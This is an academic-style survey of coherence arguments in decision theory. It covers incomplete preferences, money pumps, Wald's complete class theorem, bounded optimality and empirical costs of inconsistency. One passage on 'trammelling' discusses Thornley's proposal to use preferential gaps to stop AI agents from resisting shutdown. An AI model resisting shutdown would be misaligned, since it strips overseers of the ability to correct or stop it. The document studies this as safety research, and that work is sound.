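Thornley replied that Wentworth and Lorell consider only one way of choosing with incomplete preferences, a short-sighted veto. He proposed the Caprice Rule instead, which forbids any series of trades if another available series has a result that ranks at least as high on every one of the agent's utility functions and higher on at least one. The agent chooses arbitrarily among the rest. If John and David have mushroom and know that they can swap it for anchovy and then for pepperoni, the rule forbids them from keeping mushroom, though they might stop at anchovy.

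An agent that doesn't look ahead can't follow this rule. But Thornley points out that it also won't notice what it has missed, so the loss gives it no reason to change its preferences. He grants that a far-sighted designer might complete the preferences of a short-sighted agent. He finds this result interesting but thinks it doesn't support the traditional claim that advanced agents will see for themselves that only utility maximisers avoid dominated strategies.

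Even a designer may gain nothing from filling a gap. Suppose the agent will choose once between A and B, and two situations are equally likely. In the first, choosing B would lead to an offer of a slightly better version of A, so choosing A is a mistake. In the second, the roles of A and B are swapped, so choosing B is a mistake. If the agent chooses A with probability p, it makes a mistake with probability 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5, whatever p is. If the first situation has a probability of 60%, always choosing B reduces the risk to 40%. To reduce it further, the designer has to make the agent look ahead, and then the agent can follow the Caprice Rule without filling the gap.

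Wentworth objected that even a far-sighted agent seldom knows which trades it will be offered, and that small decision trees are a poor model of the world. Thornley answered that the agent can treat an uncertain future as a gamble. Suppose choosing B gives the agent a 50% chance of later being offered a better option, which it would accept with probability p. Choosing B is then a gamble that yields the better option with probability 0.5p and B otherwise. The agent can compare this gamble with A, and if it has no preference between them, neither choice is dominated.

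This answer depends on how an agent with gaps should compare gambles. Suppose the travel software must choose between two vouchers, and a coin flip will decide what each is worth:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Voucher 1 | Train at £55 | Flight at £55 |
| Voucher 2 | Flight at £60 | Train at £60 |

Whichever way the coin lands, the software has no preference between the two results, so a rule that compares the vouchers separately for heads and for tails allows either one. But both vouchers give an even chance of a train or a flight, and the first always costs £5 less. Over 100 trips, software that always took voucher 2 would spend £500 more for the same average mix of journeys. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (2025) argues that a rational agent must prefer the gamble that offers the same chances of better outcomes, which here is voucher 1. The software could follow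 that rule without ranking trains against flights. In *Of marbles and matchsticks*, Lederman presents a harder puzzle about gambles for agents that care about several things, and asks whether it shows that rationality requires complete preferences.

### Does the protective rule fill the gaps anyway?

Suppose the travel software swaps its £60 train ticket for the flight, and then gets an unexpected offer of the train at £65. Thornley's policy makes it refuse, just as if it preferred the flight to the train at £65. Each such refusal adds what looks like a new preference, so the software might eventually behave as though its preferences were complete, an effect known in this debate as "trammelling". This matters for AI safety because Thornley hopes to use preferential gaps to keep agents from resisting shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes simple agents that Cullen and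 colleagues (2026) have trained with this aim.

Petersen argues that trammelling doesn't occur when an agent knows its possible futures, or can at least assign probabilities to them. For example, a mule might be unable to compare a bale of hay in one direction with a bucket of water in another. Once it starts walking, an observer can predict where it will end up, but the mule still chose its direction arbitrarily, so its choice doesn't show that its preferences required that direction.

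Trammelling can occur when an agent encounters possibilities it hadn't considered, as with the unexpected offer of the train at £65. For these cases, leaving out chance events, Petersen proves that:

- If the discovery changes only the routes to outcomes and not which outcomes are available, the agent's choices stay as arbitrary as before.
- If new outcomes appear and the agent's preferences are transitive, its choice stays arbitrary among available options that it can't compare with one another and that no other option strictly beats.
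- If comparability is also transitive, so that options fall into separate classes, there are at least as many options among which the choice is guaranteed to stay arbitrary as there are classes.

In the travel example, trains and flights are the two classes. The software can still choose either the best train ticket or the best flight ticket, no matter how many offers it has seen.

Wentworth was not persuaded. He thinks the agent picks a plan at the start and then acts as though it had complete preferences, so all the trammelling happens at once. For a problem like shutdown, he cares about what the agent does after choosing, not which other plans it could have chosen.

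The disagreement is partly about how much behaviour a utility function has to explain. Any single series of choices will fit some set of complete preferences, but those preferences may not predict what the same agent chooses from another menu. Suppose the software sometimes picks the train and sometimes the flight when both cost £55, and an observer concludes that it is indifferent. If only the flight then drops to £50, the observer will predict that the software always takes the flight, but the software will still sometimes take the train. The gap therefore affects the software's policy even if no single trip reveals it.

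Thornley concedes a different weakness, which is that an agent has no reason to resist having its gaps turned into strict preferences, because the change would never make it do anything it currently disprefers. If it looks ahead and follows the protective rule, it has no reason to seek the change either. So anyone who wants the gaps to last can't rely on the agent's own preferences to preserve them.

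## Do the theorems apply when whole sets of rules are judged instead of single choices?

A money pump tests an agent's preferences one trade at a time, but an agent that acts from rules may not have those preferences. It does have a rule that turns its observations into actions. In 1947 the statistician Abraham Wald published the complete class theorem, which compares whole rules of this kind and identifies the dominated ones. Of all the theorems in this debate, it comes closest to showing that an agent made of rules must either behave like a maximiser or follow a dominated rule.

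### The complete class theorem

Suppose a warehouse robot puts each parcel on either a gentle belt or a fast one. Fragile parcels belong on the gentle belt and sturdy ones on the fast belt. The robot can't tell which kind a parcel is, but it has a scanner that is right 80% of the time for both kinds. A mismatch has a loss of 1 and a match has a loss of 0. Without randomising, the robot could follow four rules:

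| Rule | Average loss if fragile | Average loss if sturdy |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the scanner | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Always use the gentle belt | 0 | 1 |
| Always use the fast belt | 1 | 0 |
| Do the opposite of the scanner | 0.8 | 0.8 |

*Admissibility is Bayes optimality with infinitesimals* (Duanmu, Roy and Schrittesser, 2021) gives the standard definition, under which one rule dominates another if its average loss is no larger in any state and smaller in at least one. Following the scanner dominates opposing it. Once opposing the scanner is set aside, none of the remaining three rules dominates another, because each fixed rule is perfect for one kind of parcel and useless for the other.

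Now give the robot a prior, meaning a probability p that a parcel is fragile before the scanner has read it. Following the scanner has an expected loss of 0.2 whatever p is. Always using the gentle belt has an expected loss of 1 − p, and always using the fast belt has an expected loss of p. So:

- if p is below 0.2, the fast belt is best;
- if p is between 0.2 and 0.8, following the scanner is best;
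- if p is above 0.8, the gentle belt is best.

Opposing the scanner is never best, but ignoring it can be, because when nearly all parcels are fragile, one that reads "sturdy" is still probably fragile. If p is 0.9, a "sturdy" reading lowers the probability that the parcel is fragile only to (0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8), or about 69%.

Wald's theorem generalises this pattern. Under certain conditions, every undominated rule minimises expected loss for some prior. Duanmu and colleagues cite a version for problems with finitely many states, where the agent can use any rule from a finite list or randomise among them. In that case, the prior can always be chosen to give every state a positive probability. Conversely, if a rule minimises expected loss for such a prior, nothing dominates it, because a dominating rule would have a lower expected loss.

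The theorem can be pictured on a graph where each rule is a point, with its loss for fragile parcels on one axis and its loss for sturdy parcels on the other. The robot can reach any point on the straight line between two rules by tossing a weighted coin to choose between them, so the points it can reach form a shape with no dents. A prior sets the slope of a line joining points with equal expected loss. If that line slides towards zero loss, the last point of the shape that it touches is the best rule for that prior. *Aggregation of Pareto optimal models* (2021) gives an informal argument of this kind. *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) also works backwards from the rule to the prior. An undominated rule lies on the lower edge of the shape, and the slope of a line that touches the edge there without cutting through the shape gives the prior.

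So a robot whose whole program is "if the scanner reads 'fragile', use the gentle belt; otherwise, use the fast belt" behaves like a utility maximiser with a prior between 20% and 80%, even though nothing inside it represents a probability.

### One loss function

The theorem supplies a prior but assumes a loss function. Duanmu and colleagues include the loss function in their definition of a decision problem, along with the states, actions, observations and available rules. Travel software that can't rank a train against a flight has no loss function over journeys, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

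Even when a loss function exists, an observer may be unable to separate it from the prior. Suppose breaking a fragile parcel is ten times as bad as delaying a sturdy one. Following the scanner is then best if between about 2% and 29% of parcels are fragile, instead of between 20% and 80%. Someone who sees only that the robot follows its scanner can't tell whether to attribute this to a high prior probability of fragile parcels or a large loss from breaking them.

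A single loss function matters most when the agent has several rules. Suppose the robot first chooses a belt for each parcel and later puts the parcel at the top or bottom of a stack. Fragile parcels belong at the top, and a stacking mistake also has a loss of 1. The robot's two rules are "always use the gentle belt" and "always put the parcel at the bottom". Each rule is undominated on its own. The first is best if at least 80% of parcels are fragile, and the second is best if at most 20% are.

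Together, the two rules lose 1 on every parcel, because fragile parcels go to the bottom of the stack and sturdy ones go on the gentle belt. Following the scanner both times would lose only 0.4 on average for either kind. The pair of rules is therefore dominated, and no single prior fits both rules. Judging a whole set of rules can reveal a mistake that judging each rule separately would miss.

But this comparison adds belt mistakes and stacking mistakes together. If the warehouse has no way to weigh one kind against the other, following the scanner no longer dominates the old rules, because it puts 20% of fragile parcels on the wrong belt and the old rules put none there. An agent with incomplete preferences could keep both rules without choosing a dominated option.

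Problems with infinitely many states or rules need further conditions. Wald assumed, roughly, that losses vary continuously and that the relevant sets are compact, a condition that makes some infinite sets behave like finite ones. Duanmu and colleagues point out that without these assumptions, an undominated rule may not be best for any prior. They restore the connection by allowing infinitesimal probabilities, which are greater than zero but smaller than any ordinary positive number. Their theorem still requires the set of rules to be convex, meaning the agent can randomise between any two of its rules.

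### Agents without a coin

Many programs have no way to randomise. Suppose the scanner breaks, leaving the robot with its two fixed rules and a crude one that guesses from the parcel's size. The crude rule is wrong 60% of the time for both kinds of parcel. Reversing its guesses would lower that to 40%, but the robot has no program that does so. The losses for fragile and sturdy parcels, in that order, are (0, 1) and (1, 0) for the fixed rules and (0.6, 0.6) for the crude one.

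Neither fixed rule dominates the crude rule, because each has a loss of 1 for one kind of parcel, so the robot could use the crude rule without choosing anything dominated. But an agent that minimised expected loss would not choose the crude rule under any prior. The fixed rules have expected losses of 1 − p and p, and the smaller of these is never more than 0.5, which is less than the crude rule's expected loss. Both points hold for any rule that is wrong more than 50% but less than 100% of the time for both kinds.

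The theorem holds again if the robot can choose at random. If it tosses a coin to choose between the gentle and fast belts, its average loss is 0.5 for either kind of parcel. This rule dominates the crude rule, and it is one of the best rules when p is 0.5.

Without a coin, a designer could still have a reason to install the crude rule. If they had no idea how many parcels are fragile, they might want to minimise the average loss in the worst state, a standard called minimax that Wald also studied. The crude rule's average loss in its worst state is 0.6, while each fixed rule's is 1.

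Some agents gain more from randomising than this example suggests. *Why Be Random?* argues that a randomising device provably helps an agent with finite memory, even if the agent can work out the best course of action without effort. Suppose a robot must go straight on at one junction and turn at the next, but the two look identical and it can't remember whether it has already passed one. "Always turn" and "always go straight" both fail every time. Tossing a coin at each junction succeeds one time in four, but tossing a coin once to pick one of the two fixed rules still always fails. The complete class theorem requires only this second kind of randomising, so an agent can satisfy its conditions without being able to randomise at each junction.

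Zollman (2020) is more sceptical. *On the normative status of mixed strategies* concludes that it is hard to make sense of choosing actions at random without accepting some difficult consequences. The parcel robot shows part of the difficulty. If its prior is 0.5, tossing the coin does no better than following either fixed rule, and with any other prior, tossing the coin does worse than one of them.

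Sometimes an agent can average the available actions instead of tossing a coin to choose one. *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk* (2016) discusses problems in which actions can be averaged and the loss function is convex, so that the average action loses no more than the separate actions lose on average. A belt with adjustable speed might fit, since it could run at a medium speed, but a choice between two separate belts does not.

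An agent that can run only certain programs may avoid dominated rules and still not look like a utility maximiser. The guarantee also requires either that the agent can mix its programs or that its program was selected using a prior and a utility function from the start.

### Rules that work on the whole

Several accounts of bounded rationality assume probabilities and a utility function, and use them to judge rules instead of individual actions.

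In *Rule Rationality*, Aumann (2017) distinguishes two standards. An act-rational agent chooses the best act in each situation. A rule-rational agent follows the rule that works best on the whole for each kind of situation, even if that rule sometimes gives a poor result.

Aumann, a game theorist, illustrates this with the ultimatum game. In a one-time interaction, one person proposes how to split $100 with a stranger, who can accept the split or reject it and leave both with nothing. In experiments, most proposers offer the other person at least $35, and people usually reject offers of $20. Since $20 is better than nothing, rejecting it looks irrational. Aumann attributes these rejections to a rule against letting other people mistreat you, which works through feelings such as pride and the desire for revenge.

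An invented example shows how such a rule could leave a person better off. Suppose someone receives 100 offers of $20 over a lifetime, 95 of them from people they will deal with again. Rejecting any offer costs them $20, but rejecting one of those 95 also earns them $30 in better offers later. Compared with always accepting, always rejecting gains 95 × $10 − 5 × $20 = $850. Rejecting only those 95 would gain $950. But if working out whether they will deal with the person again costs more than $1 per offer, always rejecting is the better rule.

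This person would happily pick up $20 from the pavement, but an observer who saw only one of the five unrepeated games might wrongly infer that they prefer $0 to $20.

Aumann holds that evolution and learning select the rules. In *The Evolution of Economic Behaviour* (2025), he says that evolved rules usually work well but may fail in contrived scenarios, because evolution selects rules in situations that occur naturally. A money pump run by a trader who knows all the agent's rules is contrived, so an agent could be rule-rational and still be exploitable.

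The theory's weak point is that it relies on "kinds" of situation. If every situation is its own kind, rule rationality is the same as act rationality. Almost any behaviour will fit some rule that works well on the whole if a theorist can choose the kinds after seeing what people do. The theory makes predictions only when there is independent evidence of which situations people, or evolution, treat as the same kind.

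### The best program a machine can run

Aumann doesn't specify which rules are available. In 1995, two computer scientists, Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, made this precise. Their standard, bounded optimality, picks the program

l* = argmax V(l, M, E), over all programs l that machine M can run

where E is a set of possible environments with a probability for each, and V is the expected utility of what happens when the machine runs l in them. Perfect rationality would instead require the best possible action at every moment, which usually no program can deliver. A chess program that always found the right move might take 10⁵⁰ times too long.

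*Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (Halpern, Pass and Seeman, 2013) says that an agent's limits can be modelled either by subtracting utility for the computation it uses or by limiting the computation it can do. Russell and Subramanian consider only programs that can run on the agent's machine, and they account for slow computation through its effects on the world.

Their worked example is a machine that sorts letters by reading the postcodes. Its program is a fixed sequence of rules, each with a running time and an accuracy. When the next letter arrives, the machine acts on the most accurate rule it has finished running. The program is therefore a rule repertoire that uses accuracy to arbitrate between rules.

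Suppose a quick rule takes two seconds and is right 50% of the time, while a thorough rule takes five seconds and is right 90% of the time. The next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next ten seconds. A correctly sorted letter is worth 1, and anything else is worth 0.

| Program | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Quick rule only | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 |
| Thorough rule only | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 |
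| Quick rule, then thorough rule | 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.52 |

In the last row, the machine has only the quick rule's answer if the next letter arrives after two to seven seconds, and both answers if it arrives later. If the next letter always arrived after exactly six seconds, running only the thorough rule would be best, with a value of 0.9. Having more than one rule helps here because the deadline is uncertain.

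Even the best available program may send a letter to the Leeds bin if the next letter arrives after four seconds and to the London bin if it arrives after eight. These choices make no sense as preferences between bins, because when the next letter arrives has no bearing on where this one should go.

In Russell and Subramanian's simulation, the best sequence of rules outperformed the best single rule by about 7% at six letters per minute, with no extra computing resources. Its advantage grew as the letters' arrival times became more variable. They suggest that a bounded agent facing unexpected demands should have a range of default behaviours, from simple to sophisticated. This argument for rule repertoires relies entirely on expected utility, so it doesn't depend on the heterodox view that expected utility is the wrong standard in large worlds.

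Russell and Subramanian proved their results only for very simple agents, and they expect strict bounded optimality to be hard to achieve when the machine can run a wider range of programs. They therefore also define a weaker standard. A program meets it if, when run on a machine faster by some fixed factor, it would match the worst-case performance of any rival on the original machine, provided the problems are sufficiently complex. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2023), in *(Ir)rationality in AI*, likewise report that bounded optimality is often difficult to attain. Good performance alone does not show that an AI system runs the best program for its hardware.

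### Predicting which rule will pay

The letter sorter always runs its rules in the same order. A person with several strategies has to pick one for each problem. In 2017, two psychologists, Lieder and Griffiths, in *Strategy Selection as Rational Metareasoning*, proposed that people choose the strategy s with the highest expected value after allowing for the time it takes:

value of s = E[U − γT]

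Here U is the utility of the result, T is the time the strategy takes, and γ is the value of a unit of time spent on something else. Rieskamp and Otto's learning model finds the strategy that works best on average in an environment. Lieder and Griffiths' model instead uses the features of each problem to predict how well each strategy will do on it.

They tested the idea with two methods of sorting a list of numbers. Cocktail sort is quick for lists that are short or nearly in order. Merge sort is better for long lists that are nearly in reverse order. From pilot experiments in which people carried out each method by hand, Lieder and Griffiths estimated the time each would take:

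- cocktail sort: 19.59 + 0.19 × comparisons + 0.31 × moves
- merge sort: 13.98 + 1.10 × comparisons + 0.52 × moves

Suppose sorting a long, reversed list takes 500 comparisons and 500 moves with cocktail sort, but only 80 comparisons and 160 moves with merge sort. The formulas give about 270 seconds for cocktail sort and 185 for merge sort. If the same list were nearly in order, cocktail sort might need only 60 comparisons and 15 moves, or about 36 seconds.

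In the main experiment, 100 people practised both methods and then chose one for each of 18 lists, knowing they would have to carry out one of their choices. For the long, nearly reversed lists, they chose merge sort 82% of the time. Lieder and Griffiths' model had predicted that most people would match the method to the list, while the three rival models they simulated, including Rieskamp and Otto's, had predicted that people would consistently fail to do so. This is good evidence that people use a problem's features to select a strategy, but not that they select the best possible one, since the experimenters had taught them only two.

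### Whose utility?

In Russell and Subramanian's theory, the utility function is "external to the agent and its environment". It defines the designer's problem, and the agent's program need not represent it. The letter sorter maximises the post office's utility only in the sense that its program scores highest by the post office's standard. Coherence arguments apply to the post office, because it would be worse off if it installed a dominated program, but they don't show that the sorter has preferences of its own.

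The difference shows when circumstances change. Suppose a new printer puts the return address where the sorter reads the destination. An agent with the post office's goals would try to find out why letters were coming back. The sorter would keep applying its rules, because the designer used the utility function to choose the program but didn't build it into the machine. To predict what the sorter will do, an observer needs to know both what the designer wanted and which environments the designer planned for.

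In Lieder and Griffiths' theory, the utility belongs to the person who chooses the strategy, and who learns from experience how much reward each strategy brings and how long it takes. This is closer to what the coherence argument requires, because the agent itself weighs reward against time.

Aumann's account leaves it less clear whose utility matters. Rules are supposed to serve people's interests, but evolution selects rules for their effect on survival and reproduction, which may differ from what a person wants. Pride makes the question harder. If a person values avoiding humiliation, rejecting $20 may be the best act even in a single game, without invoking a rule. If pride is only a way to enforce a useful rule, the same rejection is a mistake. We can't tell from the choice alone which description is right.

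### Deciding how to decide

All three accounts face the regress that Rieskamp pointed out, in which choosing a rule requires another rule. It is also odd to assume that an agent can work out the best rule for choosing actions if it can't work out the best action, since finding the best rule looks like a harder problem. Lin notes in *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide* that people in daily life stop after finitely many steps, and says that a solution must explain why stopping is rational.

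Russell and Subramanian avoid the regress by having a designer do the optimisation instead of the agent. If the agent had to find the best way to deliberate each time it made a decision, that search would itself take time. A designer can search once, in advance, for a program that will face many decisions. Aumann attributes the optimisation to evolution and learning, which don't involve deliberation.

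In Lieder and Griffiths's account, the agent still selects its own method, but the selection takes little computation. A person choosing between two ways to sort a list might have to carry out both to find out exactly how long each would take. The person can instead predict the times from a weighted sum of features, such as the length of the list and how often a number is larger than the next one. Lieder and Griffiths estimate that a brain could do this within fractions of a second. The person learns the weights from past problems and needs no further calculation to decide whether to use them.

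These replies explain how selection can stop, but it may not stop at the best rule. A designer can miss a better program, and a person's weighted sum can be badly wrong about an unfamiliar kind of list. *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality* describes two broader responses in philosophy. The first is to weaken the standards of rationality for limited agents. The second is to judge behaviour by whether the deliberation behind it was rational, so that a reasonable process can excuse a poor result.

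The economist Barton Lipman (1991) addresses the objection in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*. He follows the regress through infinitely many levels and beyond, until the model includes the agent's view of all its options, including every way of improving that view. At that point, there is no decision procedure left to choose, and the agent takes the option it perceives as best. Lipman concludes that a theorist can consistently describe a limited agent as using an "optimal" procedure. But the procedure is optimal only as the agent perceives its options, so the agent may still overlook a better rule.

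## What does incoherence cost in practice, and what does coherence cost?

Whether an inconsistency in an agent's rules is worth fixing depends on how much the agent loses from it in ordinary use and on what the fix would take in time, computing power or lost accuracy. Most of the evidence about losses from inconsistency comes from studies of people.

### The search for costly inconsistencies

Arkes and colleagues searched 107 articles and found no working money pump. They also looked for losses caused by another inconsistency, called preference reversal. Suppose someone chooses lottery A, which offers a high chance of a small prize, over lottery B, which offers a small chance of a large one, but when asked what each ticket is worth, they say $3 for A and $5 for B. A trader can sell them B for $5, swap it for A, which they prefer, and then buy A from them for $3. The person has lost $2 and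 has no ticket.

Of 1,036 articles on such reversals, only four tested whether people went on to pay for them. All four used arbitrage, meaning trades that take advantage of the inconsistency:

- Cherry, Crocker and Shogren (2003) began with a reversal rate of 33%. It halved after three rounds of arbitrage and was below 5% after nine.
- Chu and Chu (1990) counted 55 reversals in one group before arbitrage and one after three transactions.
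- Cherry and Shogren (2007) found that only two of 54 people still reversed their preferences after three rounds.
- Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien (1985) found that the average cost of a reversal fell by 39%, although reversals were no less frequent.

So inconsistency can cost people money, but in these experiments they lost it to someone who had set out to take it, and most of them soon learned from the losses. People learn less reliably when no trader is exploiting them. Preference reversals became rarer with practice in several experiments without arbitrage, but Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2010) found no decline over six rounds, even with real money.

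Arkes and colleagues found equally little evidence of harm from other inconsistencies. None of 200 publications on choices that change with the options offered showed that this left people worse off. They also asked roughly 1,000 researchers on a mailing list for examples of incoherence making people poorer, less healthy or less accurate. Those who replied suggested ten studies, and Arkes and colleagues thought only one deserved a closer look.

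The lack of evidence that incoherence has costs doesn't show that it has none. Researchers may have thought the costs too obvious to test, or may have found nothing and been unable to publish. Four relevant tests in 1,036 articles are too few to show whether the costs are usually small.

A few studies suggest that coherence is a poor guide to how well people do. Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer asked 125 academics, nearly all economists, about a screening test for prostate cancer. The consistency and accuracy of their probability estimates had zero correlation, and the most consistent economist had the least accurate beliefs. Berg, Eckel and Johnson (2011) gave over 800 people 72 decision problems, and those who violated expected utility theory and consistency over time earned more on average.

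Bales also notes that company boards often decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences, yet companies face fierce competition. Either this kind of inconsistency rarely does them much harm, or voting has benefits that outweigh the harm.

Incoherence sometimes harms someone other than the person who is incoherent. Lindsey, Hertwig and Gigerenzer (2003) gave legal professionals realistic rape cases that included DNA evidence. When the files expressed the reliability of the evidence as conditional probabilities, 45% found the defendant guilty, compared with 32% when the files gave the same information as numbers of people. A defendant may therefore go to prison because of how an expert worded a report, while the inconsistent judge loses nothing.

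### The price of inconsistent shopping

Economists have also estimated how much a trader could take from ordinary shoppers. Suppose a household buys only bread and cheese:

| | Price of bread | Price of cheese | Bread bought | Cheese bought | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | £1 | £2 | 2 | 4 | £10 |
| February | £2 | £1 | 4 | 2 | £10 |

At January's prices, February's basket would have cost £8, so the household seems to prefer January's basket. But January's basket would also have cost £8 in February, so the household also seems to prefer February's. A trader who could buy each basket in the month when it was cheap and sell it to the household in the other month would make £2 each time, for a total of £4, or 20% of what the household spent.

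Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011) call this percentage the money pump index in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*. They applied it to two years of supermarket records from 494 households in a Midwestern American city, divided into 26 four-week periods. Of these households, 396 were inconsistent at least once. The average index was about 6%, or $12.80 of a typical monthly food bill of $213. The index was higher for older, poorer and less educated households.

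The 6% applies only to the periods that conflict. A typical household was inconsistent on two of the 325 possible pairs of periods, so a trader who exploited it perfectly would have made roughly $50 over two years, about 1% of the household's food spending. The trader is hypothetical, and no household actually lost money this way.

Many of the inconsistencies may come from errors in the price data, because the records listed shelf prices but some shoppers used coupons. Echenique and colleagues found that price errors of this size could account for every violation. Their test tends to favour that conclusion, but even when they assumed errors a fifth as large, only about 5% of the violations were too big to explain.

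Counting violations is also a poor way to judge shoppers, because a low count doesn't show that someone is choosing well. When Echenique and colleagues simulated households that divided their budgets at random, only three or four of the 494 were inconsistent.

They show that if a shopper uses one utility function for some purchases and another for the rest, a trader can profit even from tiny price changes, and the profit grows with the difference between what the shopper would buy under each function. An agent whose rules reflect different priorities would have the same weakness. But the households showed no sign of this weakness between seasons. Their purchases of ice cream and other food conflicted no more between summer and winter than between winter and spring.

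*Money Pumps and Bounded Rationality* (2024) refines the measure by distinguishing two notions of a money pump, each corresponding to a different notion of utility maximisation. The amount a trader could extract is therefore meaningful only if we know which notion of maximisation the agent is supposed to satisfy.

### Consistency and wealth

In *Who Is (More) Rational?*, Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014) provide the best evidence that consistency goes with doing well. They gave 1,182 adults from a Dutch survey panel 25 problems each. In each problem, a person divided a budget between two accounts, and points usually cost more in one account than in the other. A random draw with equal odds then decided which account counted.

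They scored each person by how far the budgets would have to shrink before the choices no longer conflicted. The household that bought bread and cheese would score 0.8, because the conflict disappears if its budgets fall from £10 to £8. The average score was 0.881.

In the main analysis of 517 households, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with about 18% more household wealth, after controlling for income, education and occupation. Other versions of the analysis gave figures between 15% and 19%. Adding further controls, such as income in earlier years, made little difference.

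This is still a correlation. Choi and colleagues interpret the score as a sign of general decision-making ability, which would improve both a person's choices in the experiment and their finances. On that reading, inconsistency is a symptom of poor decision-making, and removing it wouldn't necessarily make anyone richer.

The result also doesn't count against following rules. The score measures whether some utility function fits the choices, and one does fit the choices that many simple rules produce. Someone who always divides the points equally scores 1. So does someone who puts everything in the first account, even when the second would give more points for the same money and the same chance of winning. When Choi and colleagues also counted that kind of mistake, the average score fell to 0.733.

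### Why perfect coherence can take too long

Checking beliefs for inconsistency takes work, because someone with n beliefs has n(n − 1)/2 pairs to compare. Arkes and colleagues imagine a person who knows 150 people and has 20 beliefs about each. That makes 3,000 beliefs and 4,498,500 pairs. At one second per pair, checking them would take about 156 eight-hour days.

Checking beliefs in pairs can also miss inconsistencies. Take "Arden is larger than Brock", "Brock is larger than Calby" and "Calby is larger than Arden". Any two of these claims can be true together, but all three can't. An inconsistency can involve any group of beliefs, and n beliefs form 2ⁿ groups. Shortcuts exist for many cases, but no known method is quick for all of them.

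Choosing the best act raises the same difficulty. Suppose a robot must decide which of 50 parcels to load into a van, and each pair of parcels travels well or badly together. There are 2⁵⁰ possible loads, so a computer checking a billion per second would need 13 days. With 100 parcels, it would need about 40 trillion years. Cleverer methods solve many cases much faster, but the problem is "NP-hard". *Rational analysis, intractability, and the prospects of ‘as if’-explanations* (van Rooij, Wright and colleagues, 2014) explains that no algorithm can solve every case of an NP-hard problem in a realistic time, assuming the widely accepted but unproved conjecture that P ≠ NP. Maximising expected utility is also NP-hard in general.

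It is tempting to reply that an agent needn't calculate expected utility if it only behaves as if it did. A bird can fly without knowing any aerodynamics. But an agent that always picked the best load would be solving the loading problem, whatever was happening inside it. Bales attributes this argument to Bossaerts and colleagues (2018) as well as to van Rooij and colleagues, who examine five meanings of "as if" and conclude that none avoids the difficulty:

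- The agent might use a physical process instead of calculating. But no known physical process solves NP-hard problems quickly. Researchers have made such claims about soap bubbles and folding proteins, and none has held up.
- The agent might work implicitly, as a neural network does. But the limit applies to every kind of algorithm, including those that networks carry out.
- Evolution or learning might have done the work in advance. But then evolution or learning would have had to solve the problem. *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* makes this objection to the adaptive toolbox, Gigerenzer's repertoire of evolved and learned rules.
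- The agent might use heuristics. But a quick heuristic that always found the best act would be exactly the algorithm that can't exist, and an agent whose heuristic sometimes misses the best act isn't behaving as if it maximised. van Rooij, Wright and Wareham (2010), in *Intractability and the use of heuristics in psychological explanations*, also reject heuristics as an explanation of how people compute intractable functions.
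- The agent might approximate the best act. This works for some problems, but for others even a good approximation is intractable.

These results concern an agent that has to maximise a particular utility function in every situation it might meet. The difficulty comes from combining coherence with complicated goals in a complicated world. Coherence alone isn't necessarily hard, since a robot that always loads the lightest parcel and nothing else is perfectly coherent and needs almost no computing power.

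Bales also points out that an agent can make the problem tractable by representing the world more coarsely. The robot could sort its parcels into five types and choose among types, although it would miss differences within each type. Or it could come close to maximising in the situations it meets most often. So although intractability rules out a perfect maximiser of rich goals, an agent could still look like one most of the time.

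Even measuring incoherence can be intractable. With 26 shopping periods, there are about 4 × 10²⁵ possible cycles of conflicting purchases, so Echenique and colleagues looked only at cycles of up to four periods. *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, a comment on their paper by Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues, shows that calculating the mean or median money pump index is computationally hard.

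### Accuracy against coherence

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *The accuracy-coherence tradeoff in cognition* that limited agents often have to choose between coherent judgements and accurate ones. One of his examples modifies take-the-best, which judges two cities by the first cue that separates them. A city that does well on that cue wins however badly it does on all the others. A natural improvement is to stop only when one city is two cues ahead or, failing that, to pick whichever is ahead at the end. Here is a version of the example with three invented cities and six cues, from the most valid down:

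| Cue | Arden | Brock | Calby |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | yes |
| 2 | no | yes | yes |
| 3 | yes | yes | no |
| 4 | yes | yes | no |
| 5 | yes | no | no |
| 6 | yes | no | no |

Calby beats Arden on the first two cues, so the rule stops there and picks Calby. Brock falls behind Calby on cue 1 but wins on cues 3 and 4, so the rule picks Brock. Arden falls behind Brock on cue 2 but wins on cues 5 and 6, so the rule picks Arden, and the three judgements form a cycle.

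Take-the-best would instead rank the cities Calby, Brock, Arden. Counting every "yes" would rank them Arden, Brock, Calby. Both rankings are coherent, but they disagree about every pair, so one could be wrong about all three pairs. A cycle always gets at least one pair right and at least one wrong.

Thorstad expects the modified rule to be more accurate than take-the-best in many environments, though he doesn't test this. The example also shows that effort matters, along with accuracy and coherence. An agent that counted all six cues would avoid the cycle, but it would have to look up every cue for every comparison. The modified rule becomes incoherent because it saves effort on some comparisons and not on others.

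Using several rules can have the same effect. Suppose a shopper compares muesli and granola carefully, picks muesli, and then buys it every week until a scheduled review. Meanwhile, the muesli boxes shrink and their price rises. In week 9 the shopper still buys muesli, even though granola is 10p off. In week 10 the review is due and the shopper buys granola at full price, although the only change since week 9 is that granola costs more.

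The shopper could be consistent by never reviewing the choice, but would then keep buying the worse cereal. Reviewing it every week would also make the shopper consistent, but if a review takes £1 worth of time and the wrong cereal wastes 20p a week, weekly reviews cost more than they could save. Reviewing occasionally is the only one of the three policies that produces the inconsistency, and it is the best of them if the cereals change slowly enough.

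Thorstad thinks this pattern is common. An agent with more rules is more likely to have a good one for each situation, but also more likely to apply different rules to similar problems. In *Accuracy and Coherence*, he uses this trade-off to explain why people seem less coherent than other animals, although people also face many more kinds of choice in which researchers could find incoherence.

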